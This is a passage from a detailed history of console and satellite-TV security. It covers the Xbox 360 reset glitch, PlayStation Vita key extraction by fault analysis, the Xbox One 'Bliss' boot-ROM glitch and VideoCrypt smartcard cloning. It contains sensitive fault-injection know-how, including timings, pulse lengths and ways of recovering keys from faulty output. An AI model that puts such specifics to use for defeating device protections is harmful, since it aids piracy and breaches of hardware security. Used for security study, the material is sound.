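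In September, a researcher called Jordy reported a hypervisor flaw that would have given deeper access. Sony paid him $50,000 and corrected it, according to Galván's *As PS5 Jailbreaking Accelerates, Sony Rewards User Who Found Critical Flaw*. Another developer, Andy Nguyen, had been using the flaw to run Linux and had asked Jordy to keep quiet about it. On 19 October 2026, a developer called Gezine showed apparent kernel access on the newest firmware, 14.10, but didn't publish the method. According to Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026), copying games would also require a new hypervisor exploit, and none had appeared.

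The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, and within a day someone ran unapproved code on it, though without gaining control of the system. The first public jailbreak came 16 months later, in October 2026, when Sammy Hajhamid published ns2jb. It starts with an error in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app that costs about $25. Deleting items from a list made a 32-bit number overflow, which let a program read and write memory it should not have reached. Hajhamid tested on two consoles with a mechanical switch to restart them, according to mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026). He used OpenAI's Codex to look for flaws, and The Geek's *SmileBasic 4 помогла частично взломать Nintendo Switch 2 без модчипа* reports that the search took about two weeks. The jailbreak could modify games and copy their files, but it did not control the kernel and was lost at each restart.

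Nintendo closed the Switch 2 flaw in November with firmware 23.5.0. Hackers had already used it to copy the new *Zelda* game on the day of its release, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nintendo's latest Zelda remake already circulating online as a Switch 2 ROM*. The update contained no new master key, so people could still copy new cartridges that hold a full game, according to a specialist account quoted in Infobae's *Así es como está Nintendo frenando la piratería y las emulaciones* (2026). Nintendo has still kept more control than it had with the first Switch, because the known flaw is in software that it can update.

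### Design errors and physical access

Harrison and colleagues argue that design and implementation mistakes caused most modchips, and that better engineering would have stopped them. Their detailed console cases are all Microsoft's, but those from Nintendo and Sony also fit the argument. The Wii's faulty hash comparison, the Switch's missing length check and Sony's reuse of a number in its signatures were ordinary errors that a careful reviewer could have caught before release. Several of the attacks required no physical work beyond inserting a disc or a USB stick.

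Some of the mistakes were decisions about money. Huang recommended that the Xbox check a public-key signature rather than rely on any wire being secure, but he doubted that the code would fit in 512 bytes, and a larger boot ROM cost more. Encrypting the fast connection would have raised the power needed to drive it more than tenfold. Microsoft knew that the wire was exposed but misjudged how much it would cost someone to read it.

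The argument also depends on how Harrison and colleagues classify attacks. Five of their classes cover failures of design or implementation, and a sixth covers attacks that no digital design could prevent, such as tampering with an analogue fan circuit. Almost any successful attack on a processor therefore counts as a design or implementation failure. They even class glitching as an implementation error, though it works by making correct code misbehave. Their best evidence that careful design suffices was the Xbox One, but they wrote before hackers broke it in March 2026.

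Possession mattered even though the makers' errors were to blame. Huang realised that the real boot code was elsewhere when he erased the false version and the console still started. The timing attack on the Xbox 360 required thousands of restarts, and the tweezer attack required opening the case. An owner can run such experiments for months without anyone noticing, and has a good chance of finding whatever errors the maker left. Three experienced companies left errors in every console described here, so new tamper-resistant hardware will probably contain some too.

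Product histories are good evidence that an attack is possible and of roughly what its equipment cost, but poor evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Huang rejected opening the Southbridge because it was difficult and expensive, and after the $33 board worked, no one had a reason to find out how much opening the chip would cost. Likewise, the final Xbox 360 board may have resisted modchips because it was strong, or because hackers could easily buy an older one. A state that wanted a specific secret could pay for a more expensive attack that console hackers had no reason to try.

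The histories also rarely record how much work an attack took, and AI tools may be changing that amount. Hajhamid's search with Codex took two weeks. Jordy said he would not delay his report to Sony because someone else had used AI tools to find the same hypervisor flaw a few hours after he did. Both accounts come from the hackers themselves, but if they are typical, software errors that once went unnoticed for years because few skilled people were looking will be found sooner.

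## The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack and fault injection against consoles

For two years, Microsoft had stopped owners of fully updated Xbox 360s from running their own code. Its updates blocked the hypervisor versions that had a known flaw, and hackers had found no flaw in the newer ones. In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli published an attack that needed no software error. A small added circuit sent the processor a very short pulse while it was comparing two numbers, which made the comparison give the wrong result.

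### How a brief disturbance becomes a wrong answer

A processor works in time with a clock signal. At each tick, storage circuits called flip-flops capture the bits on their inputs and hold them steady. Those bits then pass through a network of logic gates, which produces the bits for the next tick. Each gate takes a moment to respond, so the ticks must be far enough apart for the slowest route through the network:

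number of gates on the route × delay per gate < time between ticks

Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, gives a delay of around 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per gate for an older type of chip. At that rate, a signal takes 900 picoseconds to pass through 30 gates. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds, the result arrives 100 picoseconds before the next tick.

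A clock glitch adds a tick too early. If the extra tick comes after 600 picoseconds, the flip-flops capture whatever is on the wires, which may be a mix of the old answer and the new one.

A voltage glitch leaves the clock alone and delays the answer. In Lu's simplified model, a gate near the start of the route stalls for as long as the power is down, so the whole route takes at least

*t* = *t*<sub>G</sub> + *Nd*

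where *t*<sub>G</sub> is the length of the glitch, *N* the number of gates and *d* the average delay per gate. A dip of 200 picoseconds turns 900 into 1,100, and the next tick comes before the answer does. Long routes fail first, and Lu names the processor's arithmetic unit as a good target. The result also depends on the data, because a loss of power does not affect a gate whose output was meant to stay low.

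The effect of a wrong bit depends on where it occurs. If it changes the code for an instruction, the processor may carry out a harmless instruction instead, effectively skipping the original. If it occurs in a result or an address, the program continues with a wrong number or reads from the wrong place.

A reset glitch uses the line that normally returns the whole processor to its starting state. On the Xbox 360, a long pulse restarted the processor, but a very short one left it running with errors. Positive Labs, a security laboratory, later tested which instructions failed. Its *Xbox 360 security in details* reports that the instructions that compare numbers and choose a branch always worked, but an instruction that copied a number from one register (a small store for a number the processor is working on) to another could leave a zero there. The zeros suggest but don't prove that the pulse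 clears some circuits without reaching the rest.

Clock glitching works only on chips with an external clock, and the attacker usually has to remove the crystal that supplies it. Voltage glitching works on many more chips because every chip needs power, but capacitors on the board smooth out short dips, so the attacker often removes them. In *Implementing Practical Electrical Glitching Attacks*, Giller (2015) tried both on the same small microcontroller and generally needed more attempts with voltage glitching. A reset glitch needs only one wire to the reset line, but it depends on a quirk of the particular processor.

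### GliGli's attack on the original model

The Xbox 360's boot ROM loads a program called CB from flash memory and checks Microsoft's signature on it. CB sets up the memory encryption and loads the next program, CD, which loads the kernel and hypervisor. To check CD, CB computes a hash of the copy in flash memory and compares it with a hash that Microsoft stored in advance.

An owner could write an altered CD to the flash memory, but its hash would differ from the stored one, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered program produce the same hash. GliGli therefore attacked the comparison, which CB made with memcmp, a standard function that returns zero if it finds no differences. The glitch left a zero in a register during the comparison, so CB continued as if the hashes matched.

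That one wrong result was enough because each program in a chain of trust checks only the next. Once CB had accepted the altered CD, no earlier program was still running that could stop it, and the owner had written CD to leave out the later checks. CD could then start Linux or a modified version of Microsoft's system.

The pulse had to arrive at the right moment, and two features of the circuit board made this easier. A contact called CPU_PLL_BYPASS turned off the circuit that multiplies the incoming clock, which slowed the processor by a factor of 128. The console also put out numbered diagnostic codes as it started, which showed what it was doing. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account, gives the sequence for the original model:

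1. At about code 36, when CB is decrypting CD, the added chip activates the bypass and the processor slows down.
2. At code 39, CB begins to compare the hashes and the chip starts counting.
3. About 62 per cent of the way through this stage, the chip sends a pulse of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on the reset line.
4. The chip waits briefly and releases the bypass, and the processor returns to its normal speed.

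Copetti's *Xbox 360 Architecture*, a history of the console's design and security, puts the slowed processor at about 25 MHz. At that speed, a 100-nanosecond pulse lasts two and a half clock cycles. Without the slowdown it would last 320, and the attacker would have much less control over which instruction it hit. Free60 gives the slowed clock as 520 kHz, which Giller repeats as the speed of the processor, but GliGli measured that figure at a test point that carries only a fraction of the processor's clock and shows 200 MHz in normal use.

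GliGli found the 62 per cent mark by experiment. He measured how long the comparison stage lasted, then sent pulses at random times within it until one worked. He tried times close to that one until he had 20 to 30 more successes, then averaged the times. The success rate followed a roughly bell-shaped curve around the best time.

This search required many restarts, but Microsoft had designed the console to stop and show red lights after five failed starts in a row. That limit was in the firmware of the system management controller, a small processor that handles the power button and the fans, and the owner could rewrite that firmware. GliGli's version kept restarting the console until a glitch worked.

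### How long an owner waits

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and takes *t* seconds, the average wait is *t*/*p*. GliGli reported an average success rate of 25 per cent, so an owner needs four attempts on average. Positive Labs gives about one attempt per second for RGH3, a later version of the hack. Together these figures give

1 second / 0.25 = 4 seconds

The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent after eight seconds and 99 per cent after sixteen.

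The success rate and the retry time in the example come from different versions, so it illustrates the method but does not give the 2011 waiting time. GliGli wrote that most consoles started in under 30 seconds but some took a few minutes. With one attempt per second and a 25 per cent success rate, a console would fail for a full minute only about three times in a hundred million. The slow starts must therefore have come from longer attempts or from consoles with a much lower success rate. GliGli suspected that the rate depended on the hash of the altered program.

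By the same formula, an owner limited to five attempts would still succeed 76 times in 100 if each attempt had a 25 per cent chance of working, but only about 5 times in 100 if each had a 1 per cent chance. A retry limit therefore helps against an unreliable glitch, provided that the owner can't remove it.

### The slim model and Microsoft's replies

Microsoft released a slimmer Xbox 360 in 2010, and GliGli's group could not find the bypass contact on its board. They tried replacing the console's main crystal with their own clock, but this was difficult and worked poorly. They then found that a video chip called HANA also generated the processor's 100 MHz clock and accepted new settings over an openly accessible connection. Changing those settings slowed the processor only about threefold, so the group shortened the reset pulse to 20 nanoseconds, which made the timing harder to get right.

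Microsoft had also changed the start-up code, splitting CB into two programs, CB_A and CB_B, and encrypting CB_B with a key derived from the CPU key, which is unique to each console. GliGli could glitch CB_A's check on CB_B, but CB_A would still decrypt whatever he put in CB_B's place, so he had to encrypt his altered version without knowing the key.

Microsoft had encrypted the program with RC4, a cipher that had also caused trouble in the original Xbox. RC4 generates a stream of pseudo-random bits and combines it with the program by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If four bits of the program are 1010 and the stream is 0110, the encrypted bits are 1100. An attacker who knows the program can combine 1010 with 1100 to get the stream, 0110, and then use it to encrypt any other four bits. To make the console decrypt 0011, the attacker combines 0011 with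 0110 and writes the result, 0101.

This required knowing part of CB_B in advance. GliGli had the decrypted CB from older consoles and guessed that CB_B began with the same few bytes. Those bytes were enough to insert a tiny program that read out the CPU key, and with the key he could decrypt the rest.

GliGli's publication probably prompted Microsoft's later changes, but it can't have prompted those in the slim model, which went on sale a year earlier. According to Copetti, Microsoft extended the split bootloader to older consoles through software updates, and the original attack could not get past version 14699. Hackers then attacked the older consoles with RGH2, the method used on the slim model.

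Another update, 15572, was meant to stop people altering the encrypted CB_B. In December 2012 Team Xecuter, which made modchips, answered with a board that glitched the console twice during one start-up to get past two checks. The board was designed to obtain the CPU key, after which the owner could use an ordinary glitch.

Microsoft also removed the wiring that carried the diagnostic codes to the underside of the board. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox 360:RGH/RGH1.2* describes the hackers' solution, an adapter that slides around the processor and presses a spring-loaded pin against the connection underneath.

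The glitch finally failed on the Winchester board, which Microsoft introduced in the last version of the console, the Xbox 360 E. In consoles sold to the public, Microsoft disabled the diagnostic and bypass signals and filtered disturbances from the reset line. Copetti dates these changes to about three years after the attack's discovery. Positive Labs also describes the board as immune to the glitch, but the software attack Bad Update works on every model, according to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*.

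### RGH3 and the console that glitches itself

RGH2 worked on most consoles, but owners could wait several minutes for it to succeed. Positive Labs later traced much of the delay to the HANA chip. When the chip's settings changed while the console was running, the clock fluctuated slightly, too little to affect games but enough to mistime the reset pulse.

The hacker 15432, who wrote Positive Labs' account, asked why people had stopped using the bypass contact on older consoles. Tests showed that it still worked after Microsoft's updates, but with the split bootloader, slowing the processor at the usual point made start-up extremely slow. He delayed the slowdown until just before the comparison and published the result in April 2015 as RGH 1.2. In August 2021 Josh Davidson, an engineer, adapted this method to slim consoles after finding the missing contact in detailed circuit diagrams. On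 those consoles, the contact slowed the processor by a factor of 640.

Because the processor was running so slowly, 15432 wondered whether the added chip was still necessary. The system management controller could already drive the reset line, and Microsoft had neither signed the controller's firmware nor protected it against rewriting. Hackers had exploited the same weakness in 2009.

The controller is much less precise than a glitch chip. It runs at 48 MHz and needs at least four clock cycles to send a pulse, so its shortest pulse lasts about 83 nanoseconds, four times as long as GliGli's pulse on the slim model. To compensate, 15432 slowed the processor further by clocking it directly from an onboard crystal, which was also steadier than HANA's adjustable clock. On slim consoles, the two methods together slowed the processor by a factor of more than 2,000. He also shortened each attempt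 by replacing CB_B with a tiny loader that CB_A could hash faster.

He published RGH3 in November 2021. It needs two soldered wires and no added chip, and Positive Labs reports that slim consoles mostly start at once and older ones within a few seconds. ConsoleMods Wiki's *RGH* lists several more variants, but these are the main ones:

| Version | Published | Consoles | Processor slowed by | Source of the pulse |
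|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGH1 | August 2011 | Original model, before the split bootloader | 128 times | Added chip |
| RGH2 | 2011 | Slim, and original model after the split | About 3 times | Added chip |
| RGH 1.2 | April 2015 | Original model after the split | 128 times | Added chip |
| RGH 1.2 V2 | August 2021 | Slim | 640 times | Added chip |
| RGH3 | November 2021 | Slim, and later boards of the original model | 128 or 640 times, plus a slower incoming clock | The console's own controller |

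Microsoft's software updates made the attack slower and more awkward for several years, but hackers kept improving it long after Microsoft had moved on to its next console, and the easiest version came ten years after the first.

### The PlayStation Vita and its hidden keys

GliGli's glitch made a check return the wrong result. Yifan Lu used a glitch to cause a software error in the PlayStation Vita, a handheld console that Sony released in 2012, and then used more glitches to calculate the console's keys.

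A security processor, which hackers nicknamed F00D, starts the Vita and handles its encryption. F00D's boot ROM reads the size of the next program from a storage chip and stops if it exceeds 222 blocks. Lu guessed that the limit protected a fixed area of memory. If a glitch could get past the check, an oversized program would overflow that area.

Lu used ChipWhisperer, an open-source board for glitching, to watch the traffic from the storage chip and then briefly short the processor's supply to ground. The right moment and duration were too hard to calculate, so a script tried combinations overnight. It found that a short worked if it started about 40,800 ticks after the trigger and lasted about 50 ticks. As long as nobody moved or touched the equipment, these settings worked more than 80 per cent of the time. The excess data overwrote the code that was running, so the processor ran Lu's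 program.

Sony's designers had expected attackers to study the timing of failures, so they made the chip wait a random time before restarting after a failed check. The delay hid which check had failed but did not prevent the glitch. The boot ROM also erased parts of itself as it ran, so Lu glitched progressively earlier stages to recover the missing code.

Control of F00D still did not reveal the keys, because Sony had built them into a separate encryption circuit. Software could select a key by number for the circuit to use but could not read the key itself. If hackers took over the processor, Sony could recover by issuing an update that used keys the hackers had not yet been able to use. This recovery depended on the keys staying inside the circuit.

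Lu (2019), in *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA*, describes how to get them out by differential fault analysis, which compares a correct result with faulty ones. The Vita used AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Leaving aside a reordering of the bytes, the last round calculates each output byte *c* from an internal byte *x* and a key byte *k*:

*c* = *s*(*x*) ⊕ *k*

Here *s* is a public substitution table and ⊕ is exclusive-or. If a glitch shortly before this step changes *x* by an unknown amount *e*, the faulty output is

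*c*′ = *s*(*x* ⊕ *e*) ⊕ *k*

Combining the two outputs cancels the key:

*c* ⊕ *c*′ = *s*(*x*) ⊕ *s*(*x* ⊕ *e*)

The attacker knows the left-hand side and the table, so only some pairs of *x* and *e* are possible. AES also spreads a one-byte error over four bytes in a known pattern, which gives four equations containing the same *e*. After enough faults, only one value of *x* fits each equation, and the key byte is *k* = *c* ⊕ *s*(*x*). Lu used a refined version that needs two suitable faulty outputs for each round, and repeated it on a second round because the Vita's keys were 256 bits long.

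Thirty master keys had extra protection because the circuit placed their output directly in another hidden key slot and never released it. But another hacker, David Morgan, had discovered that the circuit did not clear its last result and used part of it to fill out a short input. Lu could therefore work out each hidden result four bytes at a time, with at most 2³⁴ trial encryptions (4 × 2³²) instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Rented servers did this in about 15 seconds on average.

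Lu recovered 278 keys, including all 30 master keys. Some were unique to the console, and others were the same in every Vita. Lu did not attempt two other keys that encrypt one console's storage, because they would be useless elsewhere.

The whole attack cost less than $1,000, including spare circuit boards and an oscilloscope. The glitching board and a probe cost about $300, and the rented computing about $10. These figures don't count the earlier work by other hackers or Lu's own labour, which included a couple of months of failed attempts to read the keys from the chip's power use. The results appeared in early 2019, seven years after the console's release, by which time Sony had little left to protect.

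### Modchips for corrected Switches

Nintendo fixed the USB error in the boot ROM of later Switches, so hackers turned to voltage glitching for these too. Modchips such as Team Xecuter's SX Core briefly disturb the processor's power supply while the boot ROM checks the next program. The owner has to solder the chip in place, which the earlier USB attack did not require.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, a related Nvidia processor that the Switch does not use. A voltage glitch activated a bootloader that Nvidia had kept for its own use and not officially documented. This bootloader gave the attackers control in the processor's most privileged mode. They copied the boot ROM and the fuses and registers that held keys, then used them to decrypt the next start-up program. The same access would let an attacker decrypt the later programs in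 a company's product built around the chip.

According to the study, an attacker can also make a voltage glitch permanent by leaving a small implant in the device, which would be harder with lasers or radiation. Console modchips do the same thing with the owner's consent. The Tegra X2 work shows that glitching a processor of this family can expose keys as well as run code, but not how reliable the Switch modchips are or which keys they can expose.

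### What the owner gained, and why Microsoft could not take it back

A successful glitch let an Xbox 360 owner run any program and read the console's CPU key, which was of no use on any other console. In ConsoleMods Wiki's instructions, the owner copies the key from the screen and uses it to build a modified system for that console.

The glitch did not reveal Microsoft's private signing key, so hackers could not make programs that an unmodified Xbox 360 would accept. It also did not permanently change the processor, so the circuit had to repeat the glitch at every start. Microsoft could still ban modified consoles from Xbox Live, its online service.

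The hack was still a class break, although each owner had to solder wires to their own console. GliGli and his collaborators had done the difficult work once, and companies soon sold ready-made chips and installation kits.

A maker can build defences against glitches into a chip, but only before it leaves the factory. Giller lists sensors that detect a glitch, two processor cores that check each other's work, and an internal clock that inserts dummy steps at unpredictable times. He thought writing software more defensively would only delay attackers.

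Microsoft could not change how the processors in existing consoles responded to a short reset pulse. If it updated CB_A, the program that the pulse disrupted, owners could reinstall the old version. The boot ROM accepted any CB_A with Microsoft's signature, and CB_A did not check the fuses that record withdrawn versions. GliGli called the attack unpatchable for this reason. Only a different boot ROM could have rejected the old version, and changing the boot ROM would have required replacing the processor. ConsoleMods Wiki suggests disabling the circuit that burns the fuses, in case the owner installs an official update by accident.

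The Winchester board protected only new consoles, not those Microsoft had already made. Improving later units can protect the per-device keys inside them, but not a global secret that older units also hold, because an attacker can buy an older unit. Positive Labs' account mentions a used Xbox 360 bought for about $30 in 2021.

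## The Xbox One, which held for twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly took control of its boot ROM until March 2026. That is 148 months, about three times as long as Steil's slide gives for the PlayStation 3 and 37 times as long as it gives for the original Xbox. Among consoles, the Xbox One is the best public evidence that a maker can keep skilled owners out for a product's whole commercial life.

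### A design that trusted only the inside of one chip

Tony Chen, a founding member of the team behind Microsoft's online gaming service, began working on Xbox security in 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He helped design the Xbox One with the chip maker AMD. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) told a conference that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but had not done this to the Xbox One in nearly six years.

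3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), notes by people who heard Chen speak, reports that his team assumed an owner would attach equipment to every pin of the main chip and could imitate any other part of the console. The chip therefore trusted nothing that came from flash memory, the hard disk, the disc drive or even working memory. When it loaded a game, it decrypted the data internally and re-encrypted it under a different key before sending it to working memory.

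The team trusted the inside of the chip because attacking it was expensive. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, and judged that altering circuits with 28-nanometre features would not be worth the expense. Harrison and colleagues cite the same calculation as an example of designers not planning for attacks on the chip itself.

A limit of this kind matters little when one group does the research for everyone. 3mdeb also mention a group that bought several consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill. The chip was probably the Xbox 360's drive controller, since Chen described the Xbox One as uncracked.

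Microsoft also planned for errors in its own software by protecting the games, operating system, hypervisor and firmware separately. Markus Gaasedelen, who eventually broke the console, describes a "morphing key tree" in the abstract of his talk, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Its keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. During start-up, each key was available only at the stage that needed it, and a global key was available only to the boot ROM. Microsoft could therefore recover from a break in any program except the boot ROM.

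### A boot ROM built to withstand glitches

The boot ROM belongs to the Platform Security Processor, a small Arm processor in a corner of the main chip that starts before the console's other processors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives the ROM's size as about 64 kilobytes, of which roughly 19 are program code. The original Xbox's boot ROM was 512 bytes.

Nobody has reported a programming error in its code, although attackers have been able to study it. According to a comment in crtasm's Hacker News discussion, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, someone read the code from the silicon with an electron microscope. If so, someone did open the chip, despite Microsoft's reasoning about cost.

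Microsoft had also learned from the Xbox 360 reset glitch. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's detailed summary of Gaasedelen's talk, describes these changes:

| What helped attackers on the Xbox 360 | Xbox One |
|---|---|
| A reset line that accepted very short pulses | No reset line usable for glitching |
| A clock that owners could slow down | No way to slow the clock |
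| Diagnostic codes that showed how far start-up had got | Codes disabled by fuses |
| Predictable timing | 37 pauses of random length |
| One wrong comparison gave full control | Separate memory compartments, and 13 checkpoints that halt the console if a step is missing |

About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions that the ROM runs only wait. If the pauses vary independently and by similar amounts, uncertainty about what the processor is doing grows with the square root of their number, so it is about six times as large after 37 pauses as after one. An attacker who can find a signal shortly before the target avoids most of that uncertainty, because only the pauses between the signal and the target add to it.

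### Finding a signal to time from

Gaasedelen, who had never glitched a device before, began in early 2024. He used a small resistor to measure the current in the chip's supply lines and identified the line that probably fed the security processor.

His first timing signal came from an ordinary output pin. Torus, in *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, a hobbyist's account of repeating the work, explains that an unused pin picks up 100 to 200 millivolts of electrical noise. When the boot ROM sets the pin up as an output, the noise drops to zero. Immediately afterwards, the ROM checks the fuses to see whether to send diagnostic codes.

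At that moment, Gaasedelen used a transistor to short the supply line to ground for 100 to 200 nanoseconds. After hundreds of automated restarts, a glitch made the ROM ignore the fuses, and the codes appeared on unmarked contacts on the circuit board, showing him how far each start-up had got. He used this glitch only for research. The finished attack, which he called Bliss, uses two other glitches.

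Gaasedelen needed a steadier timing signal for the finished attack. The timing of the line that indicates good power varied by up to a millisecond, which was far too much. The chip also read three fuses before the boot ROM started, and each reading caused a voltage dip of about 50 millivolts. He built a circuit to amplify these dips into clear pulses. The moment he was targeting came 268 microseconds after them and varied by only 175 nanoseconds.

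### Two glitches in one start-up

Gaasedelen first attacked the routine that copies the start of the next program from flash memory into the chip. Microsoft did not trust the flash memory, but the ROM code had to copy data from it before checking that data.

The copying routine uses several of the processor's registers to carry the data, then restores their earlier values, including the address where the processor should continue. Gaasedelen filled the flash memory with his own data and glitched the instruction that restores them, so his data stayed in the registers and the processor jumped to an address he had chosen.

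This was not enough, because the ROM used a circuit called the memory protection unit to keep the copying code out of most of the security processor's memory. Gaasedelen needed another glitch to stop the ROM from turning the unit on. The ROM runs a loop that defines twelve memory regions, then activates the unit. A glitch during the loop made the processor leave it early and skip the activation.

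Disabling memory protection changed the timing for the copying glitch, and he needed millions more restarts to find the new timing. The restarts wore out several flash chips, which he replaced with an industrial-grade type. The finished attack disables memory protection and then hijacks the copying routine. The attacker's program, now inside the chip, alters some saved register values to gain the processor's highest level of control.

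All this happens before the ROM checks a signature. Making keys unavailable after each stage doesn't help, because the attacker takes over at the one stage where the global key is still available. In his demonstration, Gaasedelen copied the contents of the fuses and made the chip's encryption circuit decrypt the later start-up programs. An attacker who can use a key through that circuit can expose everything the key protects without reading the key itself.

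### How often the attack works

The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) reported a success rate of one in a million attempts. Semiconductor Engineering give a very different figure in their account of the talk. Each glitch works about 1 per cent of the time, so both work together in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one attempt in 10,000. The millions of restarts went into finding the right settings, and the press figure probably confuses that search with the attack itself.

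The waiting time fits odds of one in 10,000 better than one in a million. The CyberSec Guru reports that the tuned attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes. For an average wait of 30 minutes, odds of one in 10,000 would require between five and six attempts a second, and odds of one in a million more than 500. Even five or six is fast for a console, so the best settings may work more often than 1 per cent of the time.

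To repeat the attack, an owner needs a small microcontroller board and a transistor, and has to solder three or four wires and remove some capacitors. The parts cost far less than $600, so the 2013 console eventually failed Microsoft's own test, but only after about two years of research by Gaasedelen and more than five years after its successor went on sale.

### Good engineering or little interest

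Before Bliss, an exploit called Collateral Damage let owners run their own code in part of the system. People used it to copy decrypted games, so Microsoft's protection for those games failed in less than twelve years. According to a commenter in crtasm's thread, people then got the console's version of *Minecraft* running on a PC. One of the exploit's developers did not consider it a proper hack because it never reached the operating system that controls the console's other operating systems.

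*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that the console survived partly because of good engineering and partly because few people cared enough to break it. Most of its games were also sold for PCs, often in better versions, so pirates could copy those and cheaters could play on a PC. Commenters on Hacker News could name only a few games that weren't on PC, such as *Halo 5* and a couple of *Forza* racing games.

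Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official alternative, a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, including emulators that play games for older consoles. One commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company offered the mode so that hobbyists and pirates would have no reason to work together. If the recollection is right, Microsoft was acting on the theory that Steil proposed for the PlayStation 3. But the mode restricted memory, required government identification and excluded consoles that Microsoft had banned. Microsoft opened it to ordinary consoles only in 2016, so it can't explain why the Xbox One held for its first two years.

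Other commenters thought lack of interest was an excuse, since hackers have broken almost everything else just to show they could. The PlayStation 4 lends their view some support. It came out in the same month as the Xbox One, with a similar AMD processor and many of the same PC games, and hackers still found ways into its kernel. Having games available on PC was evidently not enough to protect a console. But the PlayStation 4 also had more exclusive games and no developer mode, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Xbox One's engineering.

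The time Gaasedelen took suggests that lack of interest was a large part of why the console held for so long. If a newcomer to glitching could break the boot ROM in about two years, several experienced teams starting in 2013 would probably have needed fewer than twelve. But he had help that they would have lacked. Torus notes that circuit diagrams of the console had leaked four or five years earlier, and Gaasedelen used AI tools to write programs that imitated the boot ROM, so he could rehearse attacks without the hardware. His success also does not show how many others tried and gave up. Skilled attackers would probably have needed several years to break the hardware, and lack of interest probably explains much of the rest of the twelve years.

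Better evidence would have to separate effort from elapsed time. Hackers could publish records of failed attempts, with the hours and equipment they used, and Microsoft could do the same for any testers it hired. A large public prize would also help, because it would raise the incentive to attack the console without changing the hardware. If experienced teams competed for it and still failed, their failure would show that the engineering had protected the console.

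### Later models and attempts to repeat the attack

Bliss works only on the earliest version of the chip, used in the 2013 consoles. Microsoft had designed circuits to detect sudden dips in the supply voltage, but they were not ready for the first consoles. The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had turned them on by the end of 2014. It was still selling the original model then, so a console that looks like Gaasedelen's may not be vulnerable. Later models also use separate processors for reset and security.

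Gaasedelen suspects that these defences have a weakness, because the chip determines during start-up whether to turn on the voltage detectors, and an attacker might be able to glitch that step. He has no plans to try it on newer hardware.

Nobody appears to have published a break of a later model's boot ROM, but that is good evidence of security only if capable people have seriously tried and failed. One Hacker News commenter wrote that nobody had even investigated the current generation. It may well be stronger than the 2013 console, since Microsoft added defences against this type of attack, but there is no public measurement of how much stronger.

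Hobbyists have begun trying to repeat the attack on the 2013 model. Torus started after the recording of the talk came out in March, using cheap, unsuitable transistors. The first ones lowered the 1.2-volt supply only to about 1.0 volt, which had no effect on the processor. Stacking two better transistors lowered it to about 0.6 volts, but the voltage rose so sharply after each glitch that the console restarted. Adding a small circuit with faster diodes softened the change, and the supply then dipped to almost 0.4 volts without restarting the console. A wrongly labelled capacitor delayed the work by another week or two. By May 2026 Torus had restored the diagnostic codes but had not yet reproduced either of the two glitches in the finished attack.

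## Satellite pay-TV cards against organised pirates

Pay television never had the protection that lack of interest may have given the Xbox One for years. Any household with a dish was a possible customer for a pirate card, and *Where piracy and profits converge* (Sullivan, 2002) cites an estimate that a "fresh hack" could be worth up to $5 million. Canadian dealers could sell altered cards for American satellite services with little legal risk. The broadcasters' one advantage over console makers was that they could post every customer a new card.

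### From a broadcast message to a picture

BSkyB, the British satellite broadcaster, protected its channels with a system called VideoCrypt, which came out in 1989. VideoCrypt cut each line of the picture in two at one of 256 points and swapped the pieces, so a line of ten dots numbered 0123456789 might go out as 4567890123. To restore the picture, the decoder needed the cut point for every line. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, explains how the smartcard supplied them:

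1. Several times a second, the broadcaster sent a 32-byte message in the invisible first lines of the picture, and the decoder passed it to the card.
2. About every 2.5 seconds, the decoder asked for an answer. The card put the latest message through a secret hash function and returned a 60-bit number.
3. The decoder used this number, called a control word, to start a pseudo-random number generator, which produced the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds.

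The broadcaster ran the same function on the same message, so both ends had the same cut points.

The messages also managed subscriptions, and one message could switch a channel on or off for up to 16 cards, addressed by number. Each message carried a four-byte signature, and the card gave no useful answer if the signature was wrong. This stopped people from working out the function by sending their own messages to the card and studying the answers.

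Every card on a channel used the same secret hash function and so gave the same answer to the same message. A pirate card needed only that function and could leave out the code that switched channels off. Anyone who extracted the program from one card could load the function into cheap microcontrollers and sell as many copies as people would buy.

### BSkyB's cards from 1993 to 2001

In early 1993 someone obtained the hash functions of BSkyB and several smaller channels, most of which used the same algorithm with a different table of keys, and clone cards followed. Kuhn did not know whether somebody at the card's maker, News Datacom, had leaked the functions or an attacker had read them from a chip, which he considered very difficult but theoretically possible. The break may therefore not have been a failure of tamper resistance. But BSkyB's card at the time, the 07 series, had a flaw that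 would have helped an attacker. If a command requested more bytes than the answer contained, the card sent up to 256 bytes, apparently including the contents of its working memory. The Nintendo Switch's boot ROM later had a similar flaw.

BSkyB first tried to disable the clones over the air by broadcasting unusual messages, to which the clones' software reacted slightly differently from the real card's. The pirates easily found and corrected the differences each time. In spring 1994 BSkyB posted new 09 cards to subscribers, and when it switched to the new function on 18 May, all the clones for its channels stopped working. The date code in the messages jumped from May to August that day, so Kuhn suspected that BSkyB had originally planned the change for August.

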